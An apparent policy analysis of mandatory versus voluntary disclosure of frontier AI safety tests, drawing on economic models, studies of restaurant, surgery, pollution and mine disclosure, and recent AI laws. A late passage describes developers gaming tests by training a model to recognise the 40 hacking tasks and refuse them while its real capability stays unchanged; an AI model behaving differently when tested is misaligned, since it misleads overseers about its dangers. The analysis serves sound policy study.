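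Let π(h) be the firm's profit when consumers expect harm h, let m be average harm, and let n be the harm that consumers expect from a silent firm under voluntary disclosure. Writing E for the average over possible results, a test is worth

E[π(h)] − π(m) under a mandate, and

E[max(π(h), π(n))] − π(n) under voluntary disclosure.

The second value is larger. Its first term is higher because the firm can choose the better of publishing and staying silent, and the amount subtracted is smaller because n is greater than m.

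Without a mandate, firms may test more and disclose more good results, which leads consumers to buy products they would otherwise have wrongly avoided. This gain can be larger or smaller than the damage from hidden bad results, and Polinsky and Shavell construct an example of each case. In both examples, nine in ten consumers value a product at 5 and the rest value it at 7, the harm is 4 or 6, and a test costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the others. If 80% of products cause the lower harm, the same firms test under either rule, and average welfare is 0.79 with the mandate and 0.70 without it. If only 25% do, no firm tests under the mandate, and average welfare is 0.15 with it and 0.163 without it. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple general condition that separates the two cases.

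### A worked example with third parties

Suppose buyers value a product at 100, and it is equally likely to cause them harm of 0 or 120. A test costs the seller 20 and shows which it is. Third parties can also use the result to protect themselves, which is worth 30 to them on average, but they pay nothing for it. Production is free, and the seller can charge whatever buyers think the product is worth.

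Under a mandate, buyers expect an untested product to cause harm of 60, so it sells for 40. If the seller tests, it can charge 100 after a good result and nothing after a bad one, since nobody would buy a product that does more harm than good. Its revenue with testing averages 50, or 30 after paying for the test, which is 10 less than it earns by not testing.

Now suppose the seller may stay silent and buyers take silence to mean a bad result. An untested product then sells for nothing, while testing still yields 30, so the seller tests. The buyers are right, because every seller tests and only those with bad results stay silent.

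| | Mandate | Silence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's profit without a test | 40 | 0 |
| Seller's profit with a test | 30 | 30 |
| Seller's choice | No test | Test |
| Welfare | 40 | 60 |

Welfare with the test is the buyers' average benefit of 50, plus 30 for third parties, minus the cost of 20, or 60. The mandate therefore lowers welfare by 20.

This result depends on the benefit of 30 to third parties. Without it, welfare would be 30 with the test and 40 without, and the seller would be right not to test. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in a working-paper version of their article, point out that the mandate is always better in an earlier model of Shavell's. Sellers in that model capture everything consumers gain from a test, so they have the right incentive to test even without a mandate. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, which leaves out third parties, firms capture only part of consumers'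 gain, and exactly half of it under a mandate if demand is linear. With frontier AI, third parties would probably account for most of the benefit that a developer ignores.

The example also assumes that third parties learn as much from silence as from a published result. A hospital might infer from a developer's silence that its model is good at cyberattacks, but it would not learn which flaw to repair. If silence gave third parties less than 10 of the 30, the mandate would be better after all.

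It also matters that every seller can afford to test. Suppose two of four sellers cannot. Of the two that can, one finds no harm and announces it, and the other finds harm of 120 and stays silent. The three silent sellers' products do an average harm of 80, so buyers pay 20 for each, and one buyer gets a product that does more harm than good. Total welfare is 120, leaving aside third parties, who cannot tell which silent seller to worry about. Under a mandate nobody would test, but total welfare would be 160. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing here but lower welfare, because the bad result stays hidden.

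### Results that already exist and tests that the law requires

A duty to publish cannot deter a test that the seller has already run. In the example, once the seller has spent the 20 on the test, requiring it to publish the result adds no cost. Welfare is then at least as high as under voluntary disclosure, and higher if buyers misinterpret a seller's silence or third parties need the details.

A mandate also would not deter a test that the seller needs anyway. If the test also helped the seller's engineers fix faults, and fixing them was worth 15 to the seller, testing under a mandate would yield 45, compared with 40 for not testing, so the seller would test and publish.

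The law could also require the test itself. The seller must then spend the 20 and publish the result, so welfare is 60, although the seller earns 30 instead of 40. Polinsky and Shavell write that requiring disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate how firms gather information, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. For example, American rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. A law that listed the dangers AI developers must test for would have similar gaps.

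Drug companies' spending suggests how much a testing requirement can matter. Drug companies cannot sell a new medicine in the United States without trial results. The 2006 paper cites an estimate that biopharmaceutical companies spent $51.3 billion on research and development in 2005, mostly on product testing. By comparison, the 20 largest manufacturers spent about $800 million in 2003 on monitoring the safety of drugs already approved. This comparison is only suggestive because the figures cover different years and groups of companies, and trials also test whether a drug works.

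A mandate also works only if someone can find out what a firm knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can do this at least some of the time, because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. If it could not, a firm with a bad result could claim to have no results. The mandate might then do more harm than having no law, because buyers who trusted it would assume that a silent firm had nothing to disclose.

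### Liability and the reason to look

A firm that must pay for the harm it causes has its own reason to learn about that harm, but whether it must pay depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, this means care in making the product, and firms take exactly as much as the law requires, so they pay nothing. Consumers bear the harm, as they do without liability, and either disclosure rule can be better. If courts also treated a failure to test as negligence, firms would have a further reason to test.

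Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. If compensation is complete, consumers do not mind how risky the product is, so publishing a test result does not affect sales, and mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect. The seller in the example could charge 100 for any product, but would expect to pay 60 in compensation if it had not tested. That again leaves it with 40, compared with 30 if it tests, so it would not test under either disclosure rule. If it also had to compensate third parties, and warning them saved it 30, a test would yield 60 and it would test under both rules.

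Strict liability can make firms want to publish unfavorable information about their products. Polinsky and Shavell consider products that users can make safer by taking precautions, such as a drug that is less harmful when taken with meals. If careless users lose their right to compensation, the firm does best when users know the risk and take the right amount of care.

Compensation is seldom complete, because victims bear legal costs and may be unable to prove what caused their injury. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2008) models a firm that knows its product's safety and can either pay to prove it or let buyers infer it from the price. If the firm bears little liability and safer products cost more to make, a safe firm can show that its product is safe by charging a price so high that an unsafe firm would lose too many sales by copying it. Buyers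 then purchase too little of the safe product because of its high price.

Invented figures illustrate the effect in their model. Buyers would buy no units of a safe product at a price of 10, and one more unit each time the price drops by 1. They would stop buying an unsafe product at a price of 8. A unit costs 2 to make if safe and 1 if unsafe. If buyers knew that the safe product was safe, its maker would sell four units at 6 and earn 16. If the maker can show safety only through its price, it must charge about 8.3 and earns only 10.6. An unsafe firm earns 12.25, so a company would have no financial reason to make its product safer.

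If proving safety costs 6, a safe firm would earn 10 by providing proof. It would rather charge the high price and earn 10.6, although buyers would gain about 6.6 from the proof. Under a mandate, a safe firm would earn 10 and an unsafe firm 6.25, so firms would earn more by being safe. Even if firms could not change how safe their products were, the mandate would raise welfare as long as at least slightly more than half of products were safe.

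When the firm bears heavy liability, the conclusion reverses. A safe product then costs the firm less overall, so the firm signals safety with a low price and sells more. Proving safety would let it raise the price, which would reduce welfare even if the proof were free. The firm would also have a reason to improve safety with or without a mandate. Mandatory disclosure and liability are therefore partly substitutes in this model. The model fits frontier AI only loosely because it assumes that only buyers are harmed, and because few customers are likely to treat an AI system's price as evidence about catastrophic risk.

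Liability has a clearer effect after a sale. In their survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) explain that a firm with no liability has no reason to tell existing customers about a newly discovered danger, since they have already paid. Strict liability or a legal duty to warn would make the firm disclose the danger if the harm was large enough.

### A similar problem in supply chains

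*Managing Supplier Social and Environmental Impacts with Voluntary Versus Mandatory Disclosure* (Kalkanci and Plambeck, 2020) models a company that buys from a distant factory and can investigate pollution and unsafe working conditions there. The manager wants to maximise the company's stock market value, and decides whether to investigate, how much to spend on reducing the harm and, if the law allows a choice, whether to tell investors. The company has to learn about the harm before it can reduce it.

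In this model, a duty to disclose deters companies from investigating and, under conditions Kalkanci and Plambeck consider plausible, increases expected harm. The duty can reduce harm only if companies face moderately high future costs from that harm. Kalkanci told Stanford's business school that "mandatory disclosure by itself is not effective" without an adequate prospect of penalties (Calvert 2020, *The Costs and Benefits of Supply Chain Transparency*). Brand damage can also serve as a penalty.

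In the supply-chain model, as in the AI case, most of the victims are outsiders. The mandate in that model always raises the company's expected profit and market value, even when it increases harm. The seller in the worked example also earns more under the mandate, 40 rather than 30, because it no longer has to test to escape suspicion. An AI developer's support for a disclosure law is therefore poor evidence that the law will make the developer search harder for dangers.

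According to Calvert, the mandate that Kalkanci and Plambeck study could also be a company's own public pledge, made before it investigates, to publish whatever it finds. An AI developer that promised to release every test result could weaken its own incentive to test in the same way. These results, like Polinsky and Shavell's, are theoretical and do not measure how much investigation any actual mandate deterred.

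### What AI developers need to know and what they can avoid learning

The usual case for AI disclosure laws starts from the claim that developers are much better informed than anyone else. If they already have the safety evidence, a duty to publish doesn't discourage testing and simply makes the evidence public. This is largely true of capability tests. Engineers use scores on programming or cyberattack tasks to check whether training worked, customers use them to learn what the model can do, and the same scores may be evidence of danger. A developer is very unlikely to stop measuring how well its model writes software just to avoid publishing the result.

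Other tests have less commercial use. A company can sell a model without learning whether it would deceive its overseers, or whether it could help an amateur make a pathogen if someone removed its safeguards. A developer also chooses how thoroughly to test. It might ask a model a few direct questions about a weapon and stop when the model refuses, or spend weeks retraining a copy not to refuse to find out what it can do. A company doesn't know what is in its records until someone examines them, and developers discovered some of the incidents of 2026 months after they happened.

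Developers' policies allow these choices. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most other developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, so its results are easy to publish and compare, but it is less likely to reveal a danger that its designers did not think of.

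Companies can obstruct evidence of risk in more ways than by declining to run a test. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, by Ezell and Bucknall, draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to distinguish four kinds of obstruction. Firms can influence what research takes place and how, control who sees it inside and outside the company, shape how much people trust it, and avoid acknowledging the risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also cites the tobacco industry, where suppressing independent research limited consumers' choices and led to expensive litigation.

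A duty to publish mainly affects who sees the evidence. It could encourage a firm to rely more on the other three methods, for example by choosing a test that is unlikely to find anything or by describing a worrying result as inconclusive. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include moving risk assessment outside the firm, protecting people who report risks, requiring firms to run experiments, and widening legal privileges. A privilege that kept a candid internal review out of court would reduce what a firm could lose by conducting one, but it would also keep some evidence from victims.

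### Whether the AI laws require tests

None of the three American statutes requires developers to run a specific test. California's Act addresses testing through the framework, which must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, as Latham & Watkins note. A framework that described no way of assessing risk would probably violate the Act, but the Act sets no minimum for how many tests a company must run or how thorough they must be.

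A large developer must run any test it has promised in its framework, so the argument that mandatory disclosure discourages testing does not apply to those tests. But the incentive to avoid bad news still affects what the developer promises. A company that expects an embarrassing result can leave the test out of its framework, or commit to it only "where appropriate".

| | Must the developer run safety tests? | What must it publish about them? |
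|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only those that a large developer's own framework promises | A summary of assessments under the framework and their results |
| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same, with a yearly outside audit of compliance from 2028 | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Under the Code, a summary where necessary; the full report goes to the AI Office |

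Transparency reports are due by the time a model is released, so the American duty to publish applies mainly to tests done before release. A developer that keeps testing a model after release does not have to publish a new report for each finding unless it substantially modifies the model. The developer is therefore freer to investigate, but the public may never learn what it found. According to the text in AGORA, the California legislature wrote that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care", and the New York State Senate's text contains the same statement. These are statements of intent and do not create a duty to test.

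Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Providers therefore cannot lawfully avoid a bad result by running no tests, although they still have some choice over how thoroughly they look for dangerous behavior.

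American legislatures could combine the two approaches. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) proposes requiring developers to conduct internal risk assessments and report on them. It also suggests letting courts compare a defendant's safety documentation with that of similar developers. A company that avoided a test its competitors routinely ran would then have to explain the omission in court.

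## Whether publication alone reduces harm to third parties

Publishing a test result makes people safer only if someone reacts in a way that leads the developer to change the model or its safeguards. The only safety measures the American statutes require of a large developer are those it promises in its own framework. If it promises little, any pressure to do more has to come from customers, investors, employees or the public.

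Studies of other industries suggest that public pressure after disclosure can reduce harm, although the best-known success is now in doubt. The more convincing cases involve frequent harm in a known place where outsiders can measure it, whereas an AI catastrophe would be rare and its victims could live anywhere.

### From a published result to a safer model

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues take from earlier research three conditions for effective disclosure: readers must be able to understand the information, act on it and verify it. When the harm falls on third parties, readers also need a reason to act, which they may lack if they are not at risk themselves. The developer must then respond by lowering the risk, though it might prefer to make its reports look better.

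The first section's invented safeguard cost a developer $10 million a year, saved it $2 million and prevented $50 million of harm to other people. The developer will install it only if going without it would cost another $8 million. Suppose a system card reveals that the safeguard is missing, and there is a 20% chance that readers notice and react. Their reaction would then have to cost the developer $40 million in lost sales, dearer financing or departing staff. Let p be the chance of a reaction, L the developer's loss from it, c the cost of the safeguard and g the developer's own saving. The developer installs the safeguard when

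p × L > c − g.

This condition does not include the $50 million of harm to others. That harm matters to the developer only if it makes readers more likely to react or makes them react more strongly.

Now suppose the reaction would cost $50 million, so that the expected loss is $10 million. The safeguard looks worthwhile at a net cost of $8 million. But if the developer could spend $1 million on a more reassuring system card, cutting the chance of a reaction from 20% to 6%, the expected loss would fall to $3 million, for a total of $4 million. The developer would then rewrite the card instead of installing the safeguard. If an outside check made readers harder to reassure, so that rewriting the card reduced the chance only to 18%, the total would be $10 million and the developer would install the safeguard.

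### Who could act on a risk to other people

Customers have the most direct power over a developer because they can take their business elsewhere, and they have good reason to do so when a model endangers them. A bank that reads that a model leaks confidential documents will look for another, but it gains almost nothing by switching if the danger is to strangers. Some customers may switch anyway, out of conscience or to protect their reputation, but they need a suitable alternative. Guha and colleagues point out that fuel-economy figures help a buyer choose between two minivans but hardly matter to someone choosing between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. A company that needs the most capable model may have only two or three to choose from.

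Investors read disclosures more closely than customers do, but they care about harm to third parties mainly when the company will have to pay for it. A pension fund with shares across the whole economy has some further reason to worry, since a catastrophe would damage its other holdings. Guha and colleagues describe possible reasons why disclosure works comparatively well in securities markets: analysts study long filings and their conclusions affect a public share price, shareholders with large claims can sue over false statements, and worried investors can easily buy other shares instead. Safety reports have no comparable body of analysts so far, and an investor in a company without listed shares cannot sell quickly.

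An insurer could charge a developer more for bad test results, or refuse to cover it. But the insurer has reason to consider only harm for which the developer is legally liable, up to the policy limit. If the limit is $500 million and a disaster does $5 billion of damage, the insurer pays at most a tenth of the damage, and the premium reflects no more than that. Insurers can also ask for test results before they sign, so they need publication less than other readers do.

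Employees can refuse to work on a model or quit, which hurts a company whose staff are hard to replace. Many of them already know more than the system card contains, but publication gives them a written commitment they can cite to their managers. They may also own shares in the company, and so lose money if safety work delays a profitable release.

Researchers can repeat tests on a released model and point out what a system card leaves out. They can put little pressure on the developer by themselves, so their influence depends on who listens to them. Journalists reach a larger audience. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) gives three examples of companies that backed down after bad publicity. Google improved its AI search answers after one of them recommended putting glue on pizza. Apple apologised and began asking users'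 permission after The Guardian reported that its contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. OpenAI removed contract clauses that stopped departing employees from criticising it, after an investigation by Vox. In each case, users or reporters revealed a problem that the company had not disclosed. These problems affected users or former staff and were easy to understand, whereas a table of scores on biological-weapons tasks is much harder to turn into a story.

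Unlike other readers of the disclosures, voters can change the law. A developer may therefore improve its safeguards early in the hope of avoiding stricter rules, in which case publication works through the threat of regulation. Voters also have a stronger motive than most customers to demand safeguards because they are potential victims, though a Californian voter is only one of several billion people at risk.

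### Restaurants, surgeons and tap water

Restaurant hygiene grades are the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. Within a month, the county voted to make restaurants display a grade card in the window. Inspectors had been visiting for years, so the publicity was the new element. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie matched inspection records to sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants between 1996 and 1998. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score, but with them, an A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

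The fall in illness was crucial because inspectors might have become more generous once a bad grade could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie treated it as evidence that kitchens had become cleaner, and officials and commentators also found it persuasive. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that supporters cited the illness figure in 61% of the debates it could identify.

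Ho and colleagues reached a different conclusion with five times as much hospital data and with laboratory reports of illness going back decades. A few years before grading began, Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which appears to have come mainly from a single egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region. In Los Angeles County, they fell by 8.2 per 100,000 people between 1997 and 1999, from 20.0 to 11.8. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, they fell by 9.3, from 20.3 to 11.0. If Orange County shows what would have happened in Los Angeles without grading, grading did not reduce salmonella cases. The researchers also applied Jin and Leslie's statistical model to the other counties of Southern California as if they had introduced grades, and found the same apparent effect there. When they used those counties as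 the comparison group and corrected the model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding. They agreed that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have improved restaurants in nearby counties as well. That seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern. In 1998, the first year of grading, salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County and 20% in Los Angeles, so the spillover would have had to be stronger than the direct effect. Ho and colleagues also tested for spillovers and found nothing significant. Their results do not prove that grades are useless, because, as they acknowledge in a working-paper version, the better designs would probably miss even a substantial effect when food poisoning comes in outbreaks and the numbers are erratic.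 Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

Diners seem to respond to hygiene information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the review website Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another. This supports the early part of the causal chain, in which a clear warning leads to lost sales. However, the study again relied on inspection results to assess restaurants' hygiene and did not measure illness directly.

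Publishing performance scores can make matters worse, as it did in heart surgery. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass operations in the early 1990s. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove et al., 2003) compared elderly patients in those states with patients elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. After publication began, bypass patients were a few per cent healthier, judging by their earlier hospital spending, apparently because surgeons and hospitals were choosing patients less likely to die. Patients and hospitals were better matched, but overall spending rose and outcomes worsened, especially for sicker people. The study covers only the first few years of publication, so it would miss any later improvement in surgical skill.

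Publishing surgeons' death rates can increase deaths if surgeons respond by turning away the sickest patients. In a hypothetical example, a surgeon has 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and ten with a 20% risk. If she operates on all of them, she can expect 3.8 deaths, a rate of 3.8%. If she turns away the ten, her published rate falls to 2%. But if those ten face a 30% risk without the operation, expected deaths among the hundred patients rise from 3.8 to 4.8. Officials adjust the published rates for how ill the patients are, but only for what appears in the records, and surgeons can see risks that the records omit.

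The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give customers a yearly report on contaminants and any breaches of legal standards. Large utilities must mail it to every customer. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003 and found that the mailed reports reduced violations by 30% to 44%, and serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Customers cannot switch suppliers, so the cause is more likely to be complaints to local politicians than lost sales. The study covers only one state, during a period when water regulation was changing in other ways, and utilities take most of the water samples themselves.

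In all three cases, the readers were the people at risk, yet the results range from a large improvement to a loss of welfare. Ho and colleagues describe the wider literature as mixed, and mention a study of nursing homes in which report cards led patients to choose better homes but had only a minimal effect.

### Pollution, fracking and mines

The Toxics Release Inventory offers closer evidence about harm to third parties. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people living nearby. American factories must report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. On the day the first figures came out in 1989, the companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4 million in stock-market value, according to James Hamilton (1995). Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen (1997) found that the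 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases had fallen by nearly half by the end of the 1990s.

It is unclear how much of that fall is due to the inventory, because all large manufacturers had to report at the same time, which left no control group, and there are no comparable figures for earlier years. The companies also estimate their own releases. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that, for some chemicals, the readings did not show the large reductions that companies reported.

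Disclosure rules for hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, allow a better test. Many American states began, at different times, to require oil and gas companies to disclose their wells and the chemicals they pump into them. Pietro Bonetti, Christian Leuz and Giovanna Michelon compared rivers and streams before and after the rules, looking for salts typical of fracking waste. Concentrations fell by 9% to 14% and stayed lower. Companies polluted less for each unit they produced, spilled less and used fewer hazardous chemicals. The researchers attribute this to public pressure, which the disclosures helped campaigners organise. States often tightened other fracking rules in the same period, so it is hard to be sure how much of the improvement came from disclosure. But the evidence on harm comes from water samples, which companies could not improve by changing what they reported.

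Mine safety is an unusual case because the records were already on a public government website. Since 2010, mining companies that file reports with the US securities regulator have also had to include their safety records in those reports. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with those of companies that do not file. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, while output per worker fell by about 0.9%. The figures apparently had more effect once they appeared in a document that investors and directors read. The rule followed an explosion that killed 29 miners in West Virginia, and the disaster may have affected large listed companies differently from small private ones. Federal inspectors could fine mines in both groups throughout, so the study measures the effect of disclosure on top of penalties.

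| Disclosure | Who bore the harm | Estimated effect | Source of the figures on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Readers, as diners | Illness down 20%; no detectable effect in the re-analysis | Hospitals and laboratories |
| Surgeon report cards | Readers, as patients | Worse outcomes for sicker patients | Hospital and death records |
| Drinking-water reports | Readers, as customers | Violations down 30–44% | Mostly utilities' own samples |
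| Toxics Release Inventory | People living near factories | Reported releases down by nearly half, cause uncertain | Companies' own estimates |
| Fracking disclosures | People living near wells and downstream | Salts in surface water down 9–14% | Water samples |
| Mine-safety records | Miners | Injuries down 13% | Mine operators and federal inspectors |
| Frontier AI safety documents | Mostly people with no link to the developer | Not measured | Developers' own tests |

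The toxics inventory and the fracking rules are most like frontier AI in terms of who bears the harm, and they suggest that publication can protect people who are not customers. But the victims of a polluting factory live around it. They know that they are at risk, they can meet in a town hall, and the factory needs the town's permission to expand. The potential victims of a language model are not grouped in one place like this. The mine-safety study is the best guide to what investors might do, since few of them face the danger themselves. It suggests that a page on safety in a financial report might influence an AI company more than a long document on its website does.

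A bigger obstacle to applying these results to AI is that catastrophes are rare. Restaurants, factories and mines cause harm every week, so readers can compare firms and see which are improving. If a safeguard halved the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 90% to 95%. The public could therefore learn almost nothing from such a decade about whether the safeguard worked. Near misses would be more informative, but under the American laws the public learns of incidents only in aggregate.

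### A model of the media as regulator

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues examine how far reputation could discipline AI companies without government. In their model, companies choose whether to make a safe product or an unsafe one, and safety costs extra. Users who adopt a product benefit if it is safe and lose if it is not. They can adopt everything, adopt nothing, or follow the advice of a media outlet. Good outlets investigate and are usually right but cost something to follow, while bad outlets are free and guess at random. Companies and users gradually copy whichever strategies earn the most.

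In one of their simulations, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A creator earns 0.4 whenever someone adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. The good outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. Users who adopt everything give creators no reason to be safe, since a safe creator earns 0.3 from each of them and an unsafe one 0.4. With users who follow the good outlet, a safe creator earns 0.26 on average and an unsafe one only 0.04. Write x for the share of users who follow the good outlet, q for its accuracy, b for what a creator earns from an adoption and k for the cost of safety. The payoffs imply that safety is the better choice when

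x × (2q − 1) × b > k.

With these figures, about 31% of users must follow the good outlet, or about 63% if the outlet is right only 70% of the time. The users who follow it protect everyone else, because creators cannot tell which users have read the news.

Following the good outlet is the best choice for users only while between about 30% and 88% of products are safe. Above that range, users do better to adopt everything and save the cost of following the outlet. Once they stop following it, creators start to skimp on safety, the outlet's reports become valuable again, and the cycle repeats. Below the range, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and neither users nor creators have a reason to change. Of more than a million starting points tested, 38.6% ended in this state, with no safe products and no users. The market could recover from it in simulations of small populations where individuals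 occasionally try something new. Safe development also collapsed when the outlet was too inaccurate, or when either investigation or safety cost too much.

A disclosure law could help in this model by making investigation cheaper and more accurate. But this result depends on counting only harm to users, a limitation the paper acknowledges. A loss of 0.8 from an unsafe product could consist of a benefit of 0.4 and harm of 1.2. If users bore only a tenth of that harm and other people bore the rest, an unsafe product would still leave its user 0.28 better off. Users would adopt it even after reading an accurate warning, so they would not pay for the good outlet, and creators would have no reason to make anything safe. Users would refuse a product they knew to be unsafe only if they bore more than a third of the harm. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues call the media a "powerful soft regulator",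 but their results support this only for dangers such as bad medical advice or leaked conversations, where the user is the victim.

### Where AI data disclosure breaks down

The closest existing test of AI disclosure is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. The law is separate from SB 53 and took effect at the start of 2026. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate three fallacies about disclosure, each of which the paper describes as a gap.

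A "specification gap" exists when the information a law requires would not achieve the law's purpose even if everyone complied. AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its training data include copyrighted material. That doesn't tell a novelist whether a company trained its model on her book. She would need a way to search the data, which no current law provides. The legislature widened the gap when it amended the bill to require "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description".

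Published safety information can lack the details that third parties need to protect themselves. For example, the details a hospital would need to defend itself against a model's hacking abilities would also help an attacker, so a developer may lawfully redact them under SB 53.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the law requires and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues illustrate it with nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often hold up as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling. AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it or provide for audits, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation under California's general law on unfair competition. A frank disclosure could help a copyright owner sue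 for far more, so a developer may find it cheaper to be vague. SB 53 names an enforcer and sets much larger penalties, but an official would still need a way to find out that a test summary was wrong.

Even accurate and well-enforced disclosure may change nothing, which Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Readers may not understand the information disclosed. American home buyers can receive 50 different disclosure forms with a federal mortgage, and these have not curbed predatory lending. Readers may also have no alternative developer to choose, because nearly all developers train on as much of the internet as they can. And a company may comply with the wording of the law without changing its practices.

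The first disclosures under AB 2013 support much of this. OpenAI briefly described its sources in general terms, and Google published a similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail. According to Shen and colleagues, none of the three companies' documents was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers use data. xAI went to court to block the law, arguing in part that rivals would gain more from the information than consumers would.

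These are early documents under one weakly enforced law, and Shen and colleagues assess their contents without measuring how developers behaved afterwards. Safety tests may also be better suited to disclosure than training data. Guha and colleagues argue that information about how a system performs is more useful than information about how it was built, since even experts often cannot predict a model's behaviour from its training data. A clear test result can help a buyer who wants a reliable product, but it is of little use to third parties unless someone with power over the developer acts on it.

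### Improving the score instead of the product

Firms learn what readers look at and adjust it. When the United States made food companies label sesame as an allergen, some began adding small amounts of sesame to bread and buns and listing it, because this was easier than keeping their bakeries free of it. The labels were accurate, but people with the allergy had fewer things to eat. Leslie told Stanford GSB (2005) that grades like those used for restaurants could cause a similar problem in health insurance, where plans might change their behaviour to earn the best grade even if the criteria did not suit them.

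Reporting thresholds also let factories appear to cut pollution more than they have. A factory has to report a chemical to the toxics inventory only if it uses more than a certain amount in a year. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds, and a factory that used 10,100 pounds and released 2,000 cuts its use to 9,900. Its published releases fall from 2,000 pounds to zero, though it pollutes almost as much as before. Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts during the 1990s might have come from factories dropping below the thresholds.

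AI developers could make disclosure less useful simply by warning about everything. Guha and colleagues note that businesses in California must warn customers about chemicals that cause cancer, and that they put up so many signs that people often ignore them. An AI developer could likewise state in every system card that its model might contribute to a catastrophe. This would protect the developer from the charge of hiding a danger, but it would not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a fairly safe one. Guha and colleagues also cite experiments in which advisers who had disclosed a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice. Nobody has tested whether publishing a risk similarly makes developers feel freer to take it.

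AI test results are particularly easy to improve without making the model safer, because the developer controls both the model and the test. The developer of the model that broke into simulated hospital software in 12 of 40 trials could train it to refuse requests that resemble those 40 tasks, then publish a score of 2 out of 40. If the model has merely learned to recognise the test, an attacker who words the request differently will succeed about as often as before. The developer could also replace the hardest tasks, give the model less time, or raise the score at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards. SB 53's ban on misleading statements should deter the crudest of these changes. But each can have an innocent explanation, and someone who sees only the published score cannot tell whether that explanation is true.

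## What publication does when only a few developers compete

Only four or five companies compete at the frontier, so each can read the safety documents its rivals publish and adjust its own speed, safety spending and openness. One more disclosure would hardly change anyone's plans in a market with thousands of sellers, but in this one, a report that one company's new model is far ahead may lead another to release its model sooner.

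Economic models differ on whether publication makes a disaster more likely when only a few developers compete, and much depends on what rivals learn. A developer may cut corners on safety to catch up if it learns how capable a competitor is, but if it can see how careful the competitor is, it has less reason to fear that its own caution will make it lose the race.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

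*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

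Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities run from 0 to a maximum µ, which determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a large advantage if µ is 0.5 and a small one if µ is 10. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would do better by changing only its own.

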